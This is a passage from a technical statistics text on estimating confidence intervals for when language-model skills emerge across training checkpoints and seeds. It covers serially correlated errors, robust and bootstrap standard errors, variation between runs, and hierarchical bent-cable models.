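An AR(1) model gives any two neighbouring checkpoints the same correlation, φ, however far apart they are in training. The package therefore requires evenly spaced observations, numbered in steps of one.

The 40 checkpoints in the running example are evenly spaced only on a logarithmic axis. If each update of the weights erases a little of an earlier disturbance, the correlation between two checkpoints' errors should depend on the number of updates between them. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates would make the AR model suitable for the errors. But the package then couldn't fit a cable in log tokens, because it uses the same variable for the curve and for the order of the errors.

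A more general program can keep the two apart. With the correlation that fades with distance, $e^{-d/\lambda}$, each checkpoint has its own coefficient, which depends on its distance $d_i$ from the previous one:

$$\varepsilon_i = \phi_i\, \varepsilon_{i-1} + \eta_i, \qquad \phi_i = e^{-d_i/\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta_i) = \sigma^2(1 - \phi_i^2)$$

Suppose λ is 20 billion tokens. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is then .94 for the first two, .55 around 100 billion tokens and .004 for the last two. For estimating a constant level, the 20 checkpoints before 100 billion tokens give about as much information as three independent ones, while the 20 after it give about as much as 14. A single φ for the whole run would be too low for the first line and too high for the second.

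Fitting this model takes one more dimension in the grid search. For each trial value of λ, the analyst subtracts $\phi_i$ times the previous equation from each equation, divides the result by $\sqrt{1-\phi_i^2}$ and runs least squares. The first checkpoint stays as it is. The best λ minimizes

$$n \ln SSE + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \ln(1-\phi_i^2)$$

The second term is needed because dividing by small numbers inflates the sum of squares when λ is large. Real scores also contain fresh noise from the evaluation, so scores from even very close checkpoints have a correlation below 1. To allow for this, the analyst can multiply $e^{-d/\lambda}$ by the share of the variance that comes from drift, but then has to work with the full covariance matrix and estimate one more quantity from the same 40 scores.

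Climate researchers often convert unevenly spaced data to an even grid instead. In *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era*, Bennedsen, Hillebrand and colleagues (2024) averaged 24,259 oxygen isotope measurements, covering 67 million years, within bins of equal length and filled empty bins by interpolation. They warn that wide bins lose data and narrow ones add artificial points. With one model and one selection rule, the number of breakpoints they found fell from seven with bins of 5,000 or 10,000 years to six with bins of 25,000 years and none with bins of 50,000 years or more.

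Log-spaced checkpoints suit this method even less. In the running example, a grid spaced at the widest gap between checkpoints would leave about nine points, only one of them before the corner at 100 billion tokens. Using the narrowest gap instead would give almost 800 points, nearly all of them interpolated.

### Robust standard errors

Another approach keeps the ordinary fit and replaces only the formula for its standard error. Heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-consistent (HAC) standard errors allow for correlation and for changes in the error variance without a specific model of either. For the average of $n$ scores, the common Newey–West version estimates the variance as

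$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\hat c_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{j}{L+1}\right)\hat c_j\right]$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the covariance between residuals $j$ steps apart. For a corner or a bend, the formula first multiplies each residual by the derivatives of the curve with respect to its parameters.

The weights shrink as $j$ grows, and the sum stops after $L$ steps. Both features make the result too small when the correlation is positive and persistent. With φ = .8 and $L$ = 3, the standard error would be 59% of the correct size even if the analyst knew every covariance exactly.

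In *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, Linden (2026) tested HAC standard errors on simulated proportions, which, like benchmark scores, are limited to values between 0 and 1. The slope changed at the midpoint of each series, and the analysis treated that date as known. Linden compared a logistic-type regression with HAC standard errors to a beta regression, which models proportions directly and includes autoregressive errors in its likelihood. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for the change in slope contained the true value.

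| Errors | Observations | Coverage with HAC errors | Coverage of the beta regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = .4 | 100 | 83% | 91% |
| AR(1), φ = .4 | 400 | 85% | 94% |
| AR(1), φ = .7 | 100 | 64% | 85% |
| AR(1), φ = .7 | 400 | 71% | 93% |
| AR(3), strong | 100 | 34% | 57% |
| AR(3), strong | 400 | 34% | 74% |

In the strong AR(3) case, with coefficients of .6, .25 and .1, the HAC standard errors were 0.22 to 0.23 times the correct size. The beta regression's standard errors were 0.55 to 0.77 times the correct size, so even a model with the right form and order gave intervals that were much too narrow.

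The comparison understates how well HAC errors can perform. Linden set $L$ to the order of the autoregression, so the AR(3) analyses used only three lags, although the correlation in such a series lasts for dozens of observations. With three lags, the standard error would be only about 0.26 times the correct size even in an infinitely long series, so most of the shortfall comes from the choice of $L$. A larger $L$ would help with 400 observations, but with 40 checkpoints the covariances at long lags are very noisy because they come from few pairs of residuals.

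Getting the autoregressive order slightly wrong barely reduced the beta regression's coverage. For series of 100 observations with milder AR(3) errors, coverage was 78% with the correct order and 77% with one lag too few or too many. Coverage depended far more on the strength of the correlation and the length of the series.

### Resampling residuals

A bootstrap estimates the interval by refitting the model many times instead of using a formula. The usual version for a curve draws residuals at random, with replacement, adds them to the fitted curve and fits the model to this artificial series. After a thousand repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the estimated corners.

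A bootstrap that draws residuals one at a time destroys their order. If ten successive scores were all above the fitted curve, their residuals end up scattered over the whole run, and the artificial series has independent errors. The bootstrap then gives about the same narrow interval as the formula for independent errors, however many repetitions the analyst runs.

Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied Voat, a site that received users from communities banned by Reddit. They looked for a break in monthly measures such as comment toxicity by fitting two lines to each series, then resampled the residuals 200 times. Because monthly values depend on one another, they rightly describe the resulting ranges as "descriptive stability checks rather than formal time-series confidence intervals".

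A block bootstrap draws stretches of successive residuals and joins them end to end. Neighbouring residuals within a block keep their correlation, which breaks only at the joins. Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation, but a run contains fewer of them. For the average of a long series, blocks of length $l$ give about the same standard error as the Newey–West formula with $L = l - 1$, so one table, which assumes φ = .8, can describe both methods.

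| Block length | Equivalent HAC lags | Standard error as a share of the correct one | Full blocks in 40 checkpoints | Full blocks in 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 59% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 78% | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 23 | 90% | 1 | 0 |

Blocks must be 24 checkpoints long to reach 90% of the correct standard error, and a run of 40 checkpoints has room for only one such block without overlap. Overlapping blocks can start at more checkpoints, but most of them share nearly all their residuals. If the checkpoints are log-spaced, a block from early in the run covers a few billion tokens, but resampling may place it where the same number of checkpoints covers hundreds of billions.

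With so few checkpoints, simulating the errors from a fitted AR model is better. Each simulated error is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. This preserves the correlation across the whole series, but the accuracy of the interval depends on the accuracy of the estimate of φ.

### When the curve and the correlation look alike

All these corrections need an estimate of φ, and that estimate depends on the curve the analyst fits. For the rainfall ratios between New Bedford and Boston, the estimates ranged from −.268 to .547. Even two methods meant to be robust to jumps disagreed, giving −.268 and .255.

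Both methods use differences between nearby values, because a jump affects only the few differences that span it. The first compares changes over two years with changes over one. For AR(1) errors, the ratio of their variances is 1 + φ, and the method estimates this ratio from medians, which a few jumps hardly affect. The second, which *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* proposes, calculates the correlation $r_d$ between successive one-year changes and estimates φ as $1 + 2r_d$. In simulations, the second method was more precise. For New Bedford, it gives nearly the same answer as fitting the three jumps at their estimated dates.

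A kink causes the same confusion. Suppose the errors in the 40-checkpoint example are independent, so the true φ is zero. An analyst who fits a straight line will find a correlation of about .8 between neighbouring residuals, because the line misses the kinked curve by similar amounts for many checkpoints in a row. The method based on one-step changes gives about .35, because it allows for jumps and a constant trend but not a change of slope. Residuals from a broken stick give an estimate slightly below zero, which is nearly right because the fitted curve has the right shape.

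Correcting for correlation can also hide real changes. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* applied two standard methods for finding jumps, PELT and wild binary segmentation, to simulated series of 500 values. The table gives the average number of jumps the methods found before and after the researchers removed the estimated correlation.

| φ | True jumps | PELT, before | PELT, after | Wild binary segmentation, before | Wild binary segmentation, after |
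|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| .5 | 3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| .75 | 0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| .75 | 3 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 31.5 | 2.5 |

The correction removes nearly all the false alarms, but at φ = .75 PELT then finds only about half of the real jumps, even though each was twice the standard deviation of the errors. Subtracting .75 times the previous value shrinks a lasting jump to a quarter of its size but reduces the noise by only a third. After the first observation at the new level, the jump is therefore about 0.76 times the standard deviation of the remaining noise.

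Bennedsen and colleagues tested intervals for the break date itself. They simulated series of 500 values with a break at 250 and serially correlated noise, and calculated the intervals with HAC errors. To make the HAC errors more accurate, they first removed part of the correlation with an AR(1) model. They also included the previous value in the regression, with a coefficient that was either fixed or allowed to change at the break.

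| Simulated series | Coefficient of the previous value | Typical 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, average step rises from 0.1 to 1, low noise | Constant | 230 to 270 | 98% |
| The same with twice the noise | Constant | 188 to 312 | 96% |
| Stationary series whose level shifts | Constant | −5 to 492 | 99.8% |
| Series that turns from stationary to a random walk | Can change | 192 to 250 | 71% |

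The interval limits in the table are medians over 1,000 simulations. A random walk whose average step changes is close to a kinked trend with very persistent noise, and the method located that break reasonably well. In the third series, the intervals nearly always contained the break but typically covered almost the entire record. When the noise in the same series was uncorrelated, the typical interval was 236 to 263, with 95% coverage. The more flexible model in the last row gave narrower intervals, but they missed the break in almost 30% of simulations.

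### A procedure for one run

No single correction is reliable with 20 to 40 checkpoints, so the analyst should find out how much the interval depends on the choice of method. These steps apply to a bend or corner in one run's scores:

1. Before fitting anything, choose the benchmark metric, the horizontal axis and the target, such as the onset or the corner. Use raw scores, since smoothing adds correlation, and record how many updates separate the checkpoints.
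2. Fit a straight line, a broken stick and a bent cable with independent errors, using a grid search. Inspect the profile deviance surface for ridges and second peaks.
3. Plot the residuals against training tokens. Calculate their correlation at several distances, separately for the early and late parts of the run if there are enough checkpoints.
4. Refit each curve with AR(1) and AR(2) errors if the checkpoints are evenly spaced in training, or with correlation that decays with distance if they are not. Repeat the grid search each time, because the best curve under independent errors can be a poor starting point.
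5. Repeat the fits with φ fixed at a few plausible values, such as .3, .5 and .8, or with λ fixed at several distances. The estimate from a short run is usually too low, so include values above it.
6. Discard a combination of curve and error model if its remaining residuals are still clearly correlated, or if its likelihood is far below that of the best one. Keep a combination that merely gives an inconveniently wide interval.
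7. Calculate the interval for the target under every remaining combination. Then simulate a thousand runs from each, apply the same method to them and count how often the interval contains the known value. If a 95% interval does so only 80% of the time, widen it until it reaches 95%.
8. Report the range from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit, and list the separate intervals beside it.

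The range in the last step contains every separate interval, so if one of the remaining combinations is correct and its interval has 95% coverage, the range has at least 95% coverage too. Discarding models based on the same data weakens this guarantee somewhat, which is a reason to discard only those that fit badly.

If step 6 doesn't rule out a straight line, the run doesn't show that the slope changed, and an interval for the change would be misleading. If the range extends past the first or last checkpoint, the run gives a limit on one side at most.

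In the running example, the interval for the corner was 87 to 115 billion tokens assuming independent errors, and 78 to 128 billion assuming errors with φ = .8. An analyst who cannot rule out φ = .8 should report the wider interval for this run, even if the estimate of φ is .5.

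## One training run or many: what the interval refers to

The corrected interval in the running example, 78 to 128 billion tokens, describes the corner in one training run. If the developers trained the same model again with a new seed, the corner would move, perhaps well outside that interval. Whether this is a problem depends on what they claim about the threshold.

### Three claims

An estimate from checkpoint scores can support a claim about one run on one set of questions, one run on a whole type of task, or the training recipe.

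| Claim | Variation the interval must include | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold lay here in this run, on these questions | Drift and jitter of the weights, random choice of tokens in the answers | Scores of the run's checkpoints |
| It lay here in this run, for this kind of task | The same, plus the choice of questions | Results for each question, or a fresh set |
| It lies here for this recipe | All of these, plus initial weights and data order | Several runs with different seeds |

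The estimated threshold is a sum of four parts:

$$\hat\tau = \mu + s + q + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's average threshold over all possible seeds, $s$ is how much later than average this run's threshold comes, $q$ is the shift due to the particular questions, and $e$ is the noise within the run. A claim about this run on these questions concerns $\mu + s + q$. A claim about this run on the whole kind of task concerns $\mu + s$, and a claim about the recipe concerns $\mu$.

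A longer stretch of training can reduce $e$, and more questions reduce $q$. But a single run has only one value of $s$. If its corner is at 100 billion tokens, the recipe's average could be 100 billion, or 70 billion if this run was slow, or 140 billion if it was fast. The scores would be the same in all three cases, so no analysis of them can separate $\mu$ from $s$.

The choice of questions can also matter a lot. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, all ten models with 410 million parameters learned to complete one repeated string. Only seven could complete every string the researchers tried, and the same model learned different strings at different times.

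### Resampling the questions

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a narrow interval can seem to support a broader claim than it does. The study tested how models learn to apply rules defined in the prompt. Each prompt assigns made-up word endings to properties such as "big" and "many" and shows three of the four possible combinations on invented words. The model must supply the fourth.

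The researchers fitted a logistic curve in log tokens to the checkpoint scores of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found where it crossed a fixed level. They then resampled their questions with replacement 300 times, refitting the curve each time. The interval was the middle 95% of the crossings.

| Skill | Level | Crossing (billion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
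| Gives the right ending for the first property | 70% | 76 | 66–88 |
| Gives the right ending for the second property | 70% | 338 | 254–480 |
| Ranks the missing combination first of four | 25% | 1,464 | 1,270–1,675 |
| Writes the missing combination | 15% | 3,586 | 3,286–4,020 |

Resampling whole questions handles $q$ well because it preserves the correlation between checkpoints that answered the same questions. But all 300 samples use the same checkpoints from the same run, so the interval of 66 to 88 billion tokens doesn't account for $s$. It also doesn't account for the drift of the weights, because a checkpoint that happened to be unusually good raises the curve in every sample.

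Yang and colleagues later tested the checkpoints on 320 new questions from the same generator. On these, the model crossed the 25% level at 1,790 billion tokens, outside the original interval. This doesn't by itself show that the interval was too narrow, because the new estimate also has sampling error. If both sets of questions are equally informative, the second estimate should fall outside the first one's 95% interval about one time in six. A gap this large should occur about 4% of the time, so the interval may be somewhat too narrow, or the gap may be due to chance. The researchers note that the re-test used new prompts, "not independently trained models".

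The larger OLMo-2-13B crossed the same level at 1,825 billion tokens on the original questions. That is about as far from 1,464 billion as the smaller model's result on the new questions. With one run of each size, we can't tell whether the larger model crossed the level later because of its size or its seed.

In some samples, the fitted curve levels off before reaching the required level. Yang and colleagues call these samples censored and calculate the percentiles from the rest, which is another gap in the method. For OLMo-2-13B's ability to write the missing combination, 8% of the samples were censored. The fit put the crossing at 8.4 trillion tokens, although the training data ended at 5 trillion.

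A sample that never crosses is evidence that the threshold may be very late or may not exist. If such samples are counted as crossing at infinity and make up more than 2.5% of the total, the 97.5th percentile is infinite, so the interval has a lower limit but no upper one. Leaving out the 8% that never cross would give a finite upper limit, but the resulting "95%" interval would contain only about 87% of all the samples.

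Yang and colleagues sensibly report no interval for that estimate. They report no crossing for three skills of the much smaller Pythia-1.4B, for which 77% to 100% of the samples were censored.

### Using runs as the observations

In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) studied how averaging a model's last checkpoints affects its quality. They write that their intervals for single runs "do not measure training-run uncertainty", because these reflect only differences between batches of test text. For the main results, they trained each version of a small model five times, calculated one result per run and based the interval on the spread of the five.

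Even these intervals don't cover all the variation a seed can cause, because the five runs had different data orders but the same initial weights. The intervals measure only how the results vary with data order when training starts from those weights.

With $m$ runs, the usual interval for the recipe's average threshold is

$$\bar\tau \pm t_{m-1} \frac{SD}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the mean of the estimated thresholds, $SD$ is their standard deviation, and $t_{m-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough idea of the spread. For three runs, $t$ is 4.30 instead of the familiar 1.96, so the margin is 2.5 standard deviations. The formula needs no correction for serial correlation, because each run contributes a single number and the runs are independent. The noise within each run is already part of the spread.

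An interval for the average of several runs is narrower than an interval for the next run. Ousherovitch and Wang also trained a larger model three times with their method. Its average on a 22-task benchmark was 0.2579, just above the pass mark of 0.2565, but only one of the three runs passed. With $m$ runs, the margin needed to cover the next run is $t_{m-1}\, SD \sqrt{1 + 1/m}$, which is about 5 standard deviations for three runs.

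Suppose that in the running example the corner's location varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15 decades. About two thirds of runs would then have their corner between 71 and 141 billion tokens. A developer with a single run can't estimate this figure but might borrow it from similar models. The within-run standard error, with φ = .8, was about 0.055 decades, and the two combine to

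$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.055^2} = 0.16$$

The 95% interval for the recipe's average widens from 78–128 billion tokens to 49–206 billion. The less accurate large-sample formula for correlated errors would give 45–223 billion, and assuming independent errors would give 50–200 billion. So if seeds vary this much, serial correlation hardly affects the claim about the recipe, although it matters a lot for a claim about one run.

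The next table shows what a developer could conclude from several runs whose estimates average 100 billion tokens and have a standard deviation of 0.15 decades.

| Runs | 95% interval for the recipe's average (billion tokens) | 95% interval for the next run (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42–236 | 18–556 |
| 5 | 65–154 | 35–286 |
| 10 | 78–128 | 44–227 |

Three runs give a wider interval for the average than one run with a standard deviation taken from elsewhere, because the standard deviation also has to be estimated from those three runs. With so few runs, the estimate can easily be a fifth of the true value or nearly twice it.

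The value of 0.15 is an assumption and is probably too high for some skills. Aoyama and colleagues found at most 0.064 for induction heads in their seed check. With that value, the single-run interval for the recipe would be about 68 to 146 billion tokens.

Final scores also suggest a smaller spread. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, each with new initial weights and a new data order. The average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points, and the score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, by 1.6 points. On a curve that rises by 20 points per decade, 1.6 points corresponds to a shift of 0.08 decades.

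But runs that end up close together may have been further apart earlier in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token predictions of models that differ only in their seeds. The predictions became similar early in training, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, where they stayed apart. A developer who measures the spread between seeds only at the end of training could therefore underestimate how large it was when a skill appeared.

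### When some runs never acquire the skill

Reporting a mean and a standard deviation also assumes that every run has a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough models to check this. They taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. In another task, models learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size.

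At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, even though models of the same size had the same data and training settings. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer problems, and the others mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

One recipe can produce both smooth and abrupt scaling curves if its results fall into two clusters. Training one model per size draws one result from each size's distribution. The curve jumps if the draws switch from the failing cluster to the successful one between neighbouring sizes, and it is smooth if they all come from the same cluster. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one seed with a sudden breakthrough and another with an almost straight line. They note that using the same seed number at two model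 sizes creates no meaningful link between the models, so the shape of such a curve is largely due to chance.

Model size mainly changed the probability of success. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of models that scored above 20% mostly grew gradually. The exception was a sudden increase from two layers to three, where successful models first appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. That makes it a real threshold, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold at too large a size.

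A threshold based on the average score across runs may not describe any individual run. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%, and the probability of success rises steadily from 10% to 90% as models become a hundred times larger. The mean score then rises smoothly from 9% to 81%. It crosses 50% at the size where about 56% of runs succeed, but every run of that size scores either 90% or 0%.

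The mean can even move in the wrong direction. As Zhao and colleagues made the models wider in the counting task, the mean fell and then recovered, while the average among successful models rose throughout. The mean dipped only because models became less likely to succeed.

I think the probability of success at each scale is the better target. A logistic regression can estimate it from a list of runs marked as successes or failures:

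$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - x_{50})/w}}$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of model size, $x_{50}$ is the size at which half of the runs succeed, and $w$ sets how gradually the probability of success rises. The ordinary interval for $x_{50}$ is appropriate because separate runs are independent. However, the formula would not capture a sudden start like the one at three layers.

For training time, the equivalent is the share of runs that have acquired the skill after $x$ tokens. Runs that never acquire it stay in the denominator, because averaging only the successful runs would repeat the mistake of dropping the censored samples. If even one run in a hundred never acquires the skill, the mean threshold does not exist, but the median still does as long as more than half of the runs succeed.

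Estimating a probability of success takes many runs. If three out of three runs fail, the 95% interval for that probability extends up to 71%, and if ten out of ten succeed, it still extends down to 69%. A developer who finds no sign of a dangerous skill in one finished run has learned little about how often the same training recipe produces that skill.

### Partly retrained models as stand-ins

Hundreds of full training runs of a large model would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated them with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture.

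With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the models did about as well as guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture. The models' losses on the MMLU answers also formed distinct clusters, but the distribution of their training losses had a single smooth peak, so ordinary differences in training quality don't explain the clusters.

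These experiments are good evidence that a larger model can end up in one of two states by chance, but they can't show how much the threshold varies between full training runs. All 80 models started with the same lower layers, already trained on trillions of tokens. Full runs with different seeds share no such starting point, so they could vary more, or in other ways. The failing models scored below chance because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of what "emerged" was therefore the ability to use that format, which the original model had already mastered before the researchers removed two layers. Finally, the horizontal axis was the share of MMLU questions in the mixture, which has no simple conversion into pretraining tokens.

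*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* fills part of this gap with ten full training runs per model size. Some of the smallest models never learned to complete the repeated string, but all ten runs learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. These results confirm the basic pattern without relying on retrained layers, though only for elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

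### A population of bent cables

If a developer with several runs averaged their scores at each checkpoint and fit one curve, differences in timing between runs would look like a gradual change. Suppose every run in the example had a sharp corner, and the corner locations had a standard deviation of 0.15 decades between runs. The average curve would then have a wide bend, with its slope going from 10% to 90% of its total change between about 64 and 156 billion tokens.

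The longitudinal bent cable avoids this by giving every run its own curve. For run $i$ and checkpoint $j$, the score is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_{0i} + \beta_{1i} x_{ij} + \beta_{2i}\, q(x_{ij};\, \tau_i, \gamma_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The model allows autoregressive errors within a run. It also assumes that the runs' parameters come from a common distribution, and it estimates the centre and spread of that distribution together with each run's curve. The estimates for a run with noisy scores therefore depend partly on the other runs, which pulls them towards the average.

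*Flexible Bent-Cable Models for Mixture Longitudinal Data* (Khan, 2010) applies this model to CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. After the Montreal Protocol restricted CFC-11, its concentration in the atmosphere stopped rising and began to fall. The data come from eight monitoring stations, each analogous to a training run. The table gives the estimated month of the peak for three stations and for the population as a whole, with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

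| Station | Peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Barrow, Alaska | January 1993 | August 1992 – July 1993 |
| Cape Grim, Tasmania | May 1994 | February – August 1994 |
| South Pole | September 1994 | May – December 1994 |
| Population | October 1993 | August 1992 – December 1994 |

The interval estimated from Cape Grim's data alone is six months long and excludes the estimate for the population of stations, though it is a good interval for Cape Grim itself. The population's interval is more than two years long because the stations differ from one another, so a more accurate instrument at Cape Grim would not have shortened it much.

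This version assumes that every transition is gradual. The mixture model in *Therapeutic hypothermia*, by Khan, Chiu and Dubin, also allows abrupt transitions and estimates the share of each kind. For the 38 bleeding rats, an estimated 39% of transitions were gradual (interval 23% to 55%). The typical transition in the abrupt group came after 13.9 minutes (interval 10.6 to 17.3 minutes). But the standard deviation between rats in that group was 9.3 minutes, so the researchers could estimate the typical time fairly well but could predict only roughly when the next rat's temperature would start to fall.

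Modeling the abrupt group explicitly matters even when that group is small. In Khan, Chiu and Dubin's simulations, when one individual in ten had an abrupt transition, a model with only gradual transitions underestimated the typical width of the bend, and its intervals for that width contained the true value too rarely.

For language models, the mixture would need a third group for training runs that never acquire the skill. Without it, those runs would be given meaningless transition points. This happened with four rats whose temperature fell steadily from the start, with no visible bend. The model assigned them to the abrupt group because it had no group for rats without a bend. Khan, Chiu and Dubin write that adding a group is easy with enough data, but four rats were too few for them to try it. With three or five training runs, the estimated spread between runs would depend heavily on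 the analyst's choice of prior distribution. Ten runs of each size, as in the experiments on repeated strings, would be a more reasonable start.
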